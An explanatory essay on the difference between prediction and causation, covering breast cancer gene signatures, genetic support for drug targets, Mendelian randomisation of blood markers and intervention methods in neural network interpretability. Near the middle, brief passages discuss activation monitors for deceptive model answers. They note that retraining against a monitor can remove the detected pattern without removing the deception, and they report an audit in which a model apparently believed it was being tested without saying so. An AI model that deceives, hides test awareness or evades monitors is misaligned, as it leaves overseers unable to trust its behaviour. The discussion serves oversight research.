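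The third result shows that an ordinary p-value can be badly misleading. Because 30% of random gene sets reach p < 0.00001, reaching it raises a belief of 1% to 3.3% at most. If only one in 100,000 irrelevant sets could reach it, the ratio could be as high as 100,000, and the same belief could rise to 99.9%.

All of these figures are upper limits because they assume perfect power. If a study detects only half of the genes that matter, the ratio for a single gene falls from 3.8 to 1.9, and the ratio for beating 95% of random sets falls from 20 to 10. For large gene sets, a power below 90% would push the ratio below 1, so a successful prediction would count slightly against the mechanism. Power that low is unlikely, because the signature of a real mechanism should pick up the proliferation signal about as easily as a random set does.

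The calculation also assumes that candidates from outside the mechanism perform like random genes. This is reasonable for a gene picked from a list of thousands, but less so for a signature derived from fast-growing cells in a dish, which may track proliferation unusually well. Suppose that 20% of candidate signatures from outside the mechanism track proliferation this well and 60% of those beat the best random sets, while the remaining 80% of signatures do so 5% of the time. The share of all signatures from outside the mechanism that beat the best random sets is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. The highest possible ratio drops from 20 to 6.25, and a belief of 1% rises to about 6% instead of 17%.

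If the 47 published signatures were no different from random gene sets, we would expect two or three of them to beat 95% of random sets, but 18 did. The surplus shows that many of the signatures contain something random genes lack, which could be a real mechanism or just a cleaner measurement of proliferation.

Researchers can raise the ratio by making a riskier prediction. Liu and colleagues propose specifying the direction of the effect in advance, which would halve the share of single genes that succeed, from 26% to 13%, and so double the highest possible ratio to 7.7.

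Testing a single gene in a second group of patients may add little evidence, because a gene that tracks proliferation in one group will probably track it in the next. If irrelevant genes that succeed once have an 80% chance of succeeding again, the second success multiplies the odds by at most 1.25, for a total ratio of at most 4.8. If the two tests were independent, two successes would give a ratio of up to 3.8 × 3.8, or about 15.

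The breast cancer data look more like the second case. Venet and colleagues calculated hazard ratios for the 47 signatures in two groups of patients, using both death and recurrence as outcomes, and the results correlated at 0.97 or above. Replication is much better at exposing flukes. Liu and colleagues used a computer to optimise signatures on one group of patients and got hazard ratios over 20, but those signatures were useless in other groups.

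### Causes that don't predict

Failure to predict is also limited evidence. Oxygen doesn't help an insurer predict house fires because it doesn't vary from house to house, and a milder version of this problem is common. If a feature $X$ changes the target by $\beta$ for each unit, and independent factors add variance $\sigma^2$, then the share of the target's variation that $X$ accounts for is

$$\frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \sigma^2}$$

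With $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 64$, a feature with a variance of 9 accounts for 36% of the variation. In a sample where the feature's variance is only 0.25, the share is 1.5%, and a small study would probably miss it. Changing the feature by one unit has the same effect in both samples.

A cause can also add nothing to a prediction because something else always changes along with it. Joshi and colleagues describe a method related to the SAE that learns concepts from pairs of examples that differ in some way. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them. In data like this, once a model uses one of the two, adding the other won't improve its predictions.

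Compensation hides some other causes. A thermostat makes the furnace burn more gas on cold days to keep the house at 20°C. Gas use is therefore almost useless for predicting the indoor temperature, even though turning off the gas would make the house cold.

Even an intervention can miss a cause if the network starts compensating only when an experimenter interferes. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The networks used *attention heads*, components that control how much the network draws on each earlier symbol. Forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average on familiar kinds of strings, but had large effects on unfamiliar kinds. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms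 that work only on familiar inputs. They conclude that an ablation (disabling part of a network) with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

The likelihood ratio for a failed prediction is

$$\frac{1 - \text{power}}{1 - q}$$

For a single gene in the breast cancer data, $q$ is 0.26. If a study had 80% power, a failure would give a ratio of 0.2/0.74 = 0.27 and lower a belief of 30% to 10%. With 40% power, the ratio would be 0.81 and the belief would fall only to 26%. The upper limits in the table assume perfect power, which would mean that a single failure rules out the hypothesis. This is a good reason not to treat those limits as estimates.

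### Drug targets with genetic support

Some predictive features have a good record as guides to mechanisms. Drug developers need such guides badly. Every drug that enters human trials has already shown some benefit in animals, cells or another laboratory model, so that evidence doesn't separate the good candidates from the bad. According to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*, 51% of the phase II trials conducted between 2005 and 2015 failed to meet their main objective. (Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.)

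Inherited genetic variants are stronger evidence of a mechanism. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) collected 29,476 pairings of a drug's target gene with a disease the drug was meant to treat, and compared them with 81,939 known links between genes and human traits. They counted a pairing as genetically supported if variation in the same gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3% of pairings. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to the market.

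Only about 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. If 7% of them have genetic support and these are 2.6 times as likely to be approved as the rest, the success rates are roughly 23% with support and 9% without, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The ratio of 3.8 for a single gene that predicts breast cancer survival is higher, but it is the maximum for such a result, whereas 2.7 comes from counting actual successes and failures. A drug aimed at a true cause can still fail because it is toxic, doesn't reach the right tissue or costs too much, so genetic support is probably stronger evidence of causation than 2.7 suggests.

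*Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that around 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had human genetic support. To tell whether that support was informative, we would also need to know what share of failed drugs had it.

Inherited variants have several advantages over most other features:

- People have them from conception, so a disease, a doctor's decision or a hospital's equipment can't change which variants a person inherits. The expression of a gene in a tumour, by contrast, can change because the cells are dividing.
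- Which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives is close to random, so variants are less entangled with diet, income and other common causes. (Mendelian randomisation uses this fact to estimate causal effects.)
- A variant that makes a gene less active is a natural imitation of a drug that blocks the gene's product.

These advantages have limits, because ancestry can be a common cause of both a variant and a disease, and because people inherit neighbouring variants together, which makes it hard to know which gene is responsible. Minikel and colleagues found that genetic support predicted success better when researchers could be more confident about which gene a variant acted on. For diseases that result from changes in a single gene, where there is usually little doubt about which gene is responsible, the success rate was 3.7 times as high as without genetic support. We would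 expect this pattern if genetic support works by identifying causes, although Minikel and colleagues note that drugs for rare and common diseases also differ in how they are regulated and paid for.

The size of a variant's effect made no significant difference. A variant that barely changes a person's risk can therefore point to an excellent drug target. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking the enzyme made from the gene *HMGCR*, and common variants of that gene have only small effects. One explanation is that these variants change the gene's activity only slightly, while a drug can change it a lot.

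Most genes linked to a disease still don't lead to a drug. Minikel and colleagues found that approved drugs for type 2 diabetes target 4 of the 19 genes known to cause inherited forms of diabetes, but only 3 of 862 genes with weaker links to the disease. This is partly because companies have tried few of the possibilities. Across all diseases, only 1.1% of the gene-disease pairings that genetics supports have reached human trials.

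The data are also retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* objected that, in earlier versions of this analysis, most of the drugs had not been chosen for their genetic support, so the benefit of choosing drugs that way was unclear. The same is true of the newer data. One advantage of retrospective data is that companies can't have pushed these drugs harder because of genetic evidence they didn't yet have.

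### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that medicine needs two kinds of evidence before it accepts a causal claim, a view known as the Russo–Williamson thesis. As *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* summarises it, researchers should have evidence that the outcome varies with the supposed cause (difference-making) and evidence of a mechanism connecting the two.

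The thesis is attractive because evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism each cover a weakness in the other. Knowing how one thing could produce another makes it less likely that a correlation between them comes from a common cause. A plausible mechanism may still have no effect in patients, or another process may cancel it out, and we need data on outcomes to find out.

But it seems too strict as a general rule. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial established that encainide and flecainide increased deaths among heart attack survivors, and its researchers said they didn't know the mechanism. Doctors were right to stop prescribing the drugs to such patients before the mechanism was known. This is probably because, under Bayes' rule, knowing a mechanism mostly affects the starting odds, and a good enough trial can overcome low starting odds. For example, a likelihood ratio of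 1,000 would raise a belief from 1% to 91%.

A defender could reply that a well-run trial is evidence that *some* mechanism exists, even if nobody knows what it is. This reply answers the counterexample, but it means that requiring a mechanism adds very little to requiring a good trial.

Others think that medicine already relies too heavily on trials. *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health* describes a growing movement, including Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright, that regards randomised trials as useful only in combination with other evidence. Their view is most convincing when someone wants to apply a trial's result to different patients. The trial shows what happened to the people who took part, and knowing the mechanism helps in judging whether the same would happen to others.

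An argument can also appear to satisfy the thesis when one of its two kinds of evidence is weak. The usual argument for a breast cancer signature offers a mechanism from the laboratory and a correlation with survival in patients. But when most random gene sets also correlate with survival, the correlation is hardly evidence that the mechanism makes a difference.

### Prediction without explanation

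Many uses of a predictive feature don't depend on whether it reveals a mechanism. *Are There Limits in Explainability of Prognostic Biomarkers?* (Emmert-Streib, Manjang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a signature's *predictive utility*, its ability to sort patients by their likely outcome, from its *biological utility*, what it reveals about the disease. Hospitals use several gene expression tests, including MammaPrint, Oncotype DX and Prosigna, to estimate the outlook for patients with breast cancer. MammaPrint measures a well-known set of 70 genes, but a different 70 could easily have been chosen. This is a problem for anyone looking for drug targets, but a patient can still use the test to estimate her risk.

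A test like this can improve treatment even if the genes it measures have no effect on the cancer. Suppose that chemotherapy cuts the risk of recurrence by a third. It lowers a 30% risk by 10 percentage points but a 3% risk by only one, which may not be worth the side effects. The evidence that chemotherapy causes this reduction comes from trials, so the test only has to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

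Li and colleagues similarly propose judging an interpretation of a neural network by whether it forecasts what the network will do with new kinds of input. They trained networks on strings that fitted two different rules. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also required the brackets to be properly nested, so it allowed "( )" but not ") (". All the networks did almost perfectly on strings like those in training, but this didn't show which rule each one would apply when the rules disagreed.

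The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked whether any closing bracket came too early. They used only familiar strings, on which both rules gave the same answer. Networks with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. One-layer networks had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule, so depth could have caused both the heads and the use of the rule. But the relationship also held among two-layer and three-layer networks separately.

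Li and colleagues then disrupted the attention patterns. Networks with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as one would expect if the heads helped, but networks with the other type became better at it. Those heads predicted the rule just as well but seem to have interfered with it, perhaps as a side effect of learning it. Amplifying them to strengthen the rule would probably have weakened it.

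Li and colleagues had hundreds of tiny networks to compare, all doing artificial tasks. Someone forecasting the behaviour of one large language model has no such population to learn from.

Research on large models has nevertheless moved towards practical uses. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations for signs of trouble. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems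 without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less.

A monitor of this kind only has to predict bad behaviour, not explain it. But Lindsey also wants to find the root causes of incidents in which models misbehaved, and a feature that merely accompanied the misbehaviour would not explain why it happened.

Some tools produce output that looks like an explanation but isn't guaranteed to be one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, not faithful explanation, so a description could mention information that is in the activations but that the model never uses. Such a description can still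 be a useful lead. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers checked this with other methods.

The main risk of relying on prediction alone is that conditions change. Proliferation predicts survival mostly in breast tumours that have the oestrogen receptor, so a test that works by tracking proliferation will do worse in patients whose tumours lack the receptor. Someone who knows why the test works can anticipate this instead of having to discover it from new patients. Conditions change faster for language model monitors because developers often replace the models. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI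 develops.

People can also make a predictor unreliable by acting on it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a model's deceptive answers by detecting a pattern in its activations that accompanies deception but plays no part in it. If developers retrain the model until the monitor stops raising alarms, they may have removed the deception or only the pattern, and the monitor's output would be the same in either case.

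## Testing a feature by intervention

Doctors can estimate a person's risk of heart disease from several substances in the blood. Two of them, LDL and HDL, are particles that carry cholesterol. The liver makes a third, C-reactive protein (CRP), during inflammation. People with high LDL cholesterol or high CRP have more heart attacks than others, and people with high HDL cholesterol have fewer. Because all three markers are predictive, lowering LDL, lowering CRP and raising HDL all look like sensible aims for a drug.

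But a common cause such as smoking might change a marker and separately damage the arteries. Or the disease itself might change the marker. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* raises the possibility that heart disease too mild to diagnose increases CRP.

### Inherited variants as natural experiments

A randomised trial can test a marker only if someone has developed a drug that changes it, and large trials take years. Mendelian randomisation instead uses the near-random inheritance of genetic variants. People who inherit a version of a gene that raises LDL resemble a group assigned at random to have slightly higher LDL for life. The method has four steps:

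1. Find an inherited variant that changes the marker.
2. Measure how much each copy of the variant changes the marker.
3. Measure how much each copy changes the odds of the disease.
4. Divide the second effect by the first.

The result is the *ratio estimate*:

$$\text{effect of the marker} = \frac{\text{change in log odds of disease per copy}}{\text{change in marker per copy}}$$

*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) gives the figures needed to calculate this for ten LDL variants. Each copy of one variant raises LDL concentration by 0.20 mmol/L and the odds of a heart attack by 16%. The ratio is ln(1.16)/0.20 = 0.74, so an extra 1 mmol/L of LDL multiplies the odds by $e^{0.74}$, or about 2.1.

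The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The variant changes the marker.
- The variant has no common cause with the disease, such as ancestry.
- The variant affects the disease only through the marker.

The third assumption is Woodward's condition for moving a barometer's needle, applied to genes. Researchers can check the first assumption directly, and can partly check the second by seeing whether carriers differ from other people in traits such as weight and blood pressure. The third is the hardest to check, because a variant might act by a route that nobody has measured.

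Using several variants helps because they should give similar estimates if they all act through LDL. Eight of the ten imply that an extra 1 mmol/L of LDL multiplies the odds by between 1.4 and 2.5, but the other two imply factors of 4.5 and 11.5. The variant that gives 4.5 also raises lipoprotein(a), a different particle, so it probably breaks the third assumption. The variant that gives 11.5 had a measured effect on LDL of only 0.05 mmol/L, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error.

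### Three blood markers

The evidence on CRP comes from *Association between C reactive protein and coronary heart disease* (C Reactive Protein Coronary Heart Disease Genetics Collaboration, 2011), which combined data on 194,418 people from 47 studies. The table shows each marker's observed association beside its genetic estimate. The figures are odds or risk ratios for a rise of one standard deviation in the marker, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The outcome is coronary heart disease for CRP and heart attack for the two kinds of cholesterol.

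| Marker | Observed association | Genetic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
| CRP | 1.33 (1.23–1.43) | 1.00 (0.90–1.13) |

LDL passes the test easily. The genetic estimate of its effect is larger than the observed association, perhaps because a genetic variant affects LDL levels for a lifetime, while a blood test measures them at one moment. Voight and colleagues note that randomised trials of LDL-lowering treatments also point to a causal role.

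The genetic estimate for HDL is close to 1. Its confidence interval excludes the observed ratio of 0.62 but not a moderate benefit.

Voight and colleagues also examined one variant of the gene *LIPG*, which 2.6% of people carry. It raises HDL by 0.29 standard deviations, with no detectable effect on LDL or other risk factors. If the observed association between HDL and heart attack were causal, carriers' odds of a heart attack should be $0.62^{0.29}$ = 0.87 times those of other people. The measured odds ratio was 0.99 (0.88–1.11).

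Later data weakened this result. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, which included 122,733 cases of the disease, found that the same variant was associated with lower risk, at 0.90 (0.86–0.95) per copy. That is within the earlier study's margin of error and close to the predicted 0.87. The variant may not act through HDL alone, because *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* links it to higher levels of triglycerides, a blood fat. But higher triglycerides would be expected to increase risk, so this link doesn't explain the carriers' lower risk.

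The case against HDL therefore needs other evidence. Of the 15 variants that Voight and colleagues tested individually, six raised HDL and were associated with fewer heart attacks, but all six also affected LDL or triglycerides. Another raised HDL by only 0.01 mmol/L and was associated with 31% more heart attacks, far too large an effect for such a small change in HDL to cause.

*CANHEART* reports that two kinds of drugs that raise HDL, niacin and CETP inhibitors, also repeatedly failed to improve outcomes in large trials. A later trial of another CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, found a modest benefit, but that drug also lowers LDL. Raising HDL doesn't seem to reliably prevent heart attacks, though some ways of raising it may help.

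### C-reactive protein and the ZEUS trial

The evidence against CRP as a cause is stronger. The collaboration used four variants in the gene for CRP itself, which were unrelated to other risk factors. Each copy of one variant raises CRP by about 30%, or a quarter of a standard deviation of log CRP. If the observed association were causal, each copy should multiply the risk of heart disease by $1.33^{0.25}$ = 1.07. The collaboration found a factor of 0.99 (0.94–1.03).

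A different choice of variants could have given the wrong answer. The liver makes CRP in response to interleukin-6 (IL-6), a protein that immune cells use as a signal. *Incorporating biological and clinical insights into variant choice for Mendelian randomisation* explains that variants in the gene for the IL-6 receptor are associated with both CRP and heart disease. The likely reason is that IL-6 signalling is a common cause:

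> IL-6 signalling → CRP
>
> IL-6 signalling → heart disease

Someone who used the receptor variants to test CRP would break the third assumption and could conclude that CRP affects heart disease. When researchers used variants from across the genome, some that raised CRP were associated with more heart disease and others with less.

If this diagram is right, blocking IL-6 should prevent heart attacks even though CRP is harmless. The ZEUS trial tested ziltivekimab, a drug that blocks IL-6, on 6,376 patients with diseased arteries, chronic kidney disease and raised CRP. *ZEUS* (Campbell, 2026) reports that after two years the drug had lowered IL-6 by 76 percentage points more than a placebo and CRP by 64 points more. Yet over a median of 33 months, 17.6% of patients on the drug and 17.7% of those on placebo had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke. The hazard ratio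 was 0.99 (0.88–1.11).

This fits the genetic evidence on CRP. A 64% fall in CRP is about one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, so if the observed association were causal, the drug should have cut events by about a quarter. But the trial didn't isolate the effect of lowering CRP. As with the heart-rhythm drugs, harm caused in another way could have hidden a benefit, and serious infections were more common on ziltivekimab (20.4% against 17.9%).

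The result was more surprising for IL-6 because, besides the genetic evidence, blocking interleukin-1β, which acts upstream of IL-6, had reduced cardiovascular events in an earlier trial, CANTOS. NephJC's *ZEUS-A thunderous null result for IL-6 inhibition* reports that a later analysis of CANTOS found the benefit was proportional to the IL-6 response. That is weaker evidence than the trial itself because patients were not randomly assigned to have a large or small response, and those with a large one may have been more likely to do well anyway.

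ZEUS doesn't prove that IL-6 plays no part in heart disease. Its patients were about ten years older than those in CANTOS, and more of them had kidney disease, diabetes or heart failure. The genetic evidence also mostly concerns the IL-6 receptor, whereas ziltivekimab blocks IL-6 itself. A variant that slightly changes the receptor from birth and a drug that blocks IL-6 in 69-year-olds are different interventions, so one can lower the risk of heart disease even if the other doesn't.

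### Ablation, patching and steering

Someone studying a neural network can record and change any number inside it, whereas heart researchers have to wait for a suitable genetic variant or drug. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) notes that only computing power limits experiments on networks. The usual experiments are ablation, steering and *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

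Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used patching to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, completes sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Patching has three steps:

1. Run the model on this sentence (the *clean* run) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same sentence with two different names (the *corrupt* run).
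3. Repeat the corrupt run, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones, and see how far the model moves back towards "Mary".

Let $D$ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "Tom". The component's *recovery* is

$$\frac{D_\text{patched} - D_\text{corrupt}}{D_\text{clean} - D_\text{corrupt}}$$

A recovery of 0 means that copying the component changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. Munigety patched all 144 of the model's attention heads, one at a time. One head in layer 9 had a recovery of 1.02, and the next two highest had 0.32 and 0.11. These figures are not shares of a total, since the first alone is above 1.

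A head in layer 10 had a recovery of −0.54, so copying it pushed the model away from the right name. Munigety describes it as a backup head, but a backup head would support the right name. The researchers who first mapped these heads classified it as a "negative name mover", a head that lowers a name's score.

The three kinds of intervention answer different questions:

| Intervention | What a change in the output shows |
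|---|---|
| Ablating a component | The output depended on the component in that run |
| Copying a component from a clean run into a corrupt one | The component is enough to restore the output, given the rest of the corrupt run |
| Copying a component from a corrupt run into a clean one | The output depended on the component's having its clean value |
| Steering along a direction | Pushing in that direction is enough to change the output |

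Ablation and the second kind of patching test whether something is *necessary*, while steering and the first kind test whether it is *sufficient*. Joshi and colleagues point out that people often describe a component as "the mechanism" when they have shown only that it is sufficient.

They also consider necessity a counterfactual claim, on Pearl's third level, because it concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt. Such claims are easier to test in networks than in medicine, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one component removed and everything before it unchanged, while nobody can rerun a patient's life without LDL. The experimenter still has to decide what to put in the component's place, and the result may depend on that choice.

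### How backup routes hide a cause

Suppose a network outputs "yes" if component A *or* component B is active, and both are active on a certain prompt. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still active. Someone who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, but ablating both changes the output to "no".

Patching in the other direction finds them immediately. On a prompt where both are inactive, copying in an active A is enough to produce "yes", and so is copying in an active B. If the network instead needed both components (an AND rule), the results would be reversed:

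| Test | A *or* B is enough | A *and* B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both active, ablate A | Still "yes" | Changes to "no" |
| Both inactive, copy in an active A | Changes to "yes" | Still "no" |

Each test misses the components that the other finds, so it makes sense to use both. Ablating groups of components also helps, but the number of possible groups grows quickly, reaching 1,023 for ten components.

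### Removing fifteen features from GPT-2

Munigety's study also shows that a backup can be hard to recognise. An SAE with 1,024 features, trained on activations at the last word of these sentences, contained features that were far more active when a particular name was the answer than when it was the repeated name. For example, one was active mainly when the answer was "Mary".

Removing one of these features reduced the lead of its name over the other name by an average of 0.67, from about 3.7. This lowered the odds in favour of the right name from about 40 to 1 to about 21 to 1. Removing the feature had almost no effect on sentences with a different answer, so its effect was specific. The feature therefore contributes to the answer, but the model can get the answer right without it.

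Munigety then removed more features at once:

| Features removed | Average lead of the right name | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the network has redundant routes to the answer. This may be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. The top ten features were for ten different names, and each sentence has only one answer, so removing all ten takes away at most one feature for the right name. The other nine would have been nearly inactive.

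The size of the drop fits this explanation. If each of the 16 names is the answer equally often, ten features should affect 10/16 of the sentences, and the average lead should fall by 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42. It fell by 0.39. A better test of redundancy would remove many features that all support the same name.

A large lead can also survive the loss of a small contribution even when there is no backup. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE, so much of the information that the model uses could lie elsewhere. In the OR example, removing one component has no effect until the other is gone. If many features add to the lead, each removal has a small effect straight away, which is closer to what Munigety observed.

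The study also compared each feature's *selectivity* with the effect of removing it. Selectivity is the feature's average activity when its name is the answer, divided by its average activity when that name is the repeated one. Among the top ten features, removing the more selective ones tended to have less effect (r = −0.56). Removing the "Sid" feature, which had a selectivity of 321, reduced Sid's lead by 0.34, while removing the "Jane" feature, which had a selectivity of 19, reduced Jane's lead by 1.16.

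With ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The measurements also seem unstable: in a later test on the same kind of sentence, removing the "Sid" feature caused a drop of 0.85 instead of 0.34. The results are therefore too weak to establish that selective features are generally less important, but they are a reason not to rank features by selectivity. A selectivity ratio can be huge merely because the feature is barely active in the comparison cases, which has little to do with how strongly it affects the answer.

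These results come from one small model, one type of sentence and a small SAE. But the truth-probe ablations had a similar result, since the features most aligned with the probe were not the ones that most affected the model's answers.

### Edits that break or change too much

An intervention can also make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose that one number in a network always lies between 8 and 12, and that the next layer multiplies every possible answer's score by it. Within that range, the number doesn't affect which answer scores highest. But if an experimenter sets it to zero, every score becomes zero and the answers all tie. The ablation has a large effect, but it doesn't help explain why the model gives one answer instead of another.

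Replacing the number with its average value, or with its value on another prompt, avoids this mistake. Patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an *interchange intervention*, has this advantage because it uses only values that the component takes on real inputs. But a patched run can still combine individually ordinary values in a way that no prompt would produce, like pairing an adult's height with a baby's weight.

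An edit can also change several things at once. Suppose a network represents refusal and politeness as two directions, $r$ and $p$, each of length 1, which overlap slightly, with $r \cdot p = 0.3$. Adding 10 units of refusal then also adds 10 × 0.3 = 3 units of politeness. If the model's behaviour changes, either one could be responsible. The ZEUS trial had the same problem, because its drug lowered both CRP and IL-6.

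One can look for side effects by measuring things the edit should not affect, as Munigety did with sentences that had other answers. Random edits of the same size can serve as a negative control, as in amnesic probing.

Joshi and colleagues therefore separate two claims about steering. If adding a direction reliably makes a model refuse, the direction is a *control handle* for refusal. The stronger claim, that the model itself uses that direction to decide whether to refuse, does not follow. The direction might mix several concepts, or work through a route that the model never uses on its own. Evidence that the direction works in new situations and affects little else would make the stronger claim more plausible.

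### When several components pass the same test

Even a careful intervention rarely singles out one mechanism. If a computation passes through three stages, copying any one of them from a clean run can restore the answer. In GPT-2 small, copying activations at the position of the right name helped at every layer, while copying those at the last word helped mainly in the late layers. Both positions are on the same route, because the model carries information from the name to the end of the sentence, but in the OR example the components that pass the test are on separate routes.

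The result can also depend on how researchers divide the system into variables. Geiger and colleagues explain that researchers can describe the same network with different sets of variables, each with its own possible interventions. Suppose a network's output is $x - y$. Changing $x$ while holding $y$ fixed changes the output, so $x$ seems to be a cause. But researchers could also describe the network using $x$ and the difference $d = x - y$. Changing $x$ while holding $d$ fixed leaves the output unchanged, because $y$ has to change by the same amount. Both descriptions are accurate, so researchers who claim that $x$ affects the output have to say what they are holding fixed.

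For these reasons, Joshi and colleagues would limit the conclusion from a successful intervention to the tested edit and the tested prompts.

Munigety tested new prompts by rewording the sentences as "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to". The most important attention head was as influential as before, with a recovery of 0.96, and the name features were almost as active. But removing a name feature now reduced its name's lead by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 for the original wording in the same test. For names that the SAE had not seen in training, other features were the most active. The same feature was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate.

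The features still predicted well after the rewording. They perfectly separated sentences in which their name was the answer from sentences in which it did not appear. This was an easy test, because a feature could pass it just by responding to the presence of the name. A developer could still use the features to monitor which name the model was representing, but removing them to stop the model from choosing a name would be only half as effective as before the rewording.

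## Testing a feature without intervening

Researchers often can't change the feature they are studying. Those who study stored tumour samples can't alter the genes of patients who have already died, and those who use a language model through a website can't edit its activations. They can still check whether their analysis would have given the same result if the supposed mechanism didn't exist. They can also check whether the feature adds anything to what other features predict, and whether its relation to the target is the same in different places.

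### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe the results in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. The software divided the scan into small blocks called voxels and tested whether the signal in each changed while a photograph was on display. At a threshold of p < 0.001, it found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

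About 130 of the 130,000 voxels in a typical scan would pass this threshold by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a very lenient threshold. This correction was already a standard option in the software, but about a quarter of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not report using it.

The salmon is a negative control, a subject that is known to lack the supposed mechanism and is analyzed in the same way for comparison. If an analysis finds signs of social reasoning in a dead fish, finding them in a living person is weak evidence that the person is reasoning socially.

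### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. A network starts with random weights, the numbers that training later adjusts. Before training, it has learned nothing about language, so it can serve as the dead salmon. The researchers gave film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and trained probes to predict from its activations whether each review was positive. The probes did better than chance.

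To judge a trained network, they recommend running the same analysis on many random copies of it and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The formula also works for other negative controls, such as random gene sets the same size as a signature.

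In the researchers' own tests, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The last test used probes on a small language model, Pythia-160M, to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. Probes on the final layers beat those on networks that were random after the first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

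Even in a network with random weights, the words "excellent" and "awful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn which is which. Failing this control therefore means that a probe could have found the information without the network learning anything, not that the layer lacks it. The sentiment probes did beat the random networks by a wider margin in later layers, so a larger test might have found a difference.

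SAE features can pass a similar test of interpretability even when the underlying network was never trained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes, with either trained or random weights, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A language model described each feature after seeing text that activated it, then used the description to predict which words in other passages would activate the feature. In many cases, especially in the larger models, its predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

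Heap and colleagues also gave a trained network random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect features with no consistent meaning. Features of random networks do have meanings, but usually simple ones, such as a single word. In trained networks, but not random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. So an accurate description of a feature isn't evidence that the network learned it, but the variety of words that activate it is a useful clue.

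In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the network. They fixed part of it at random values, or kept its directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest as usual.

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
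| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

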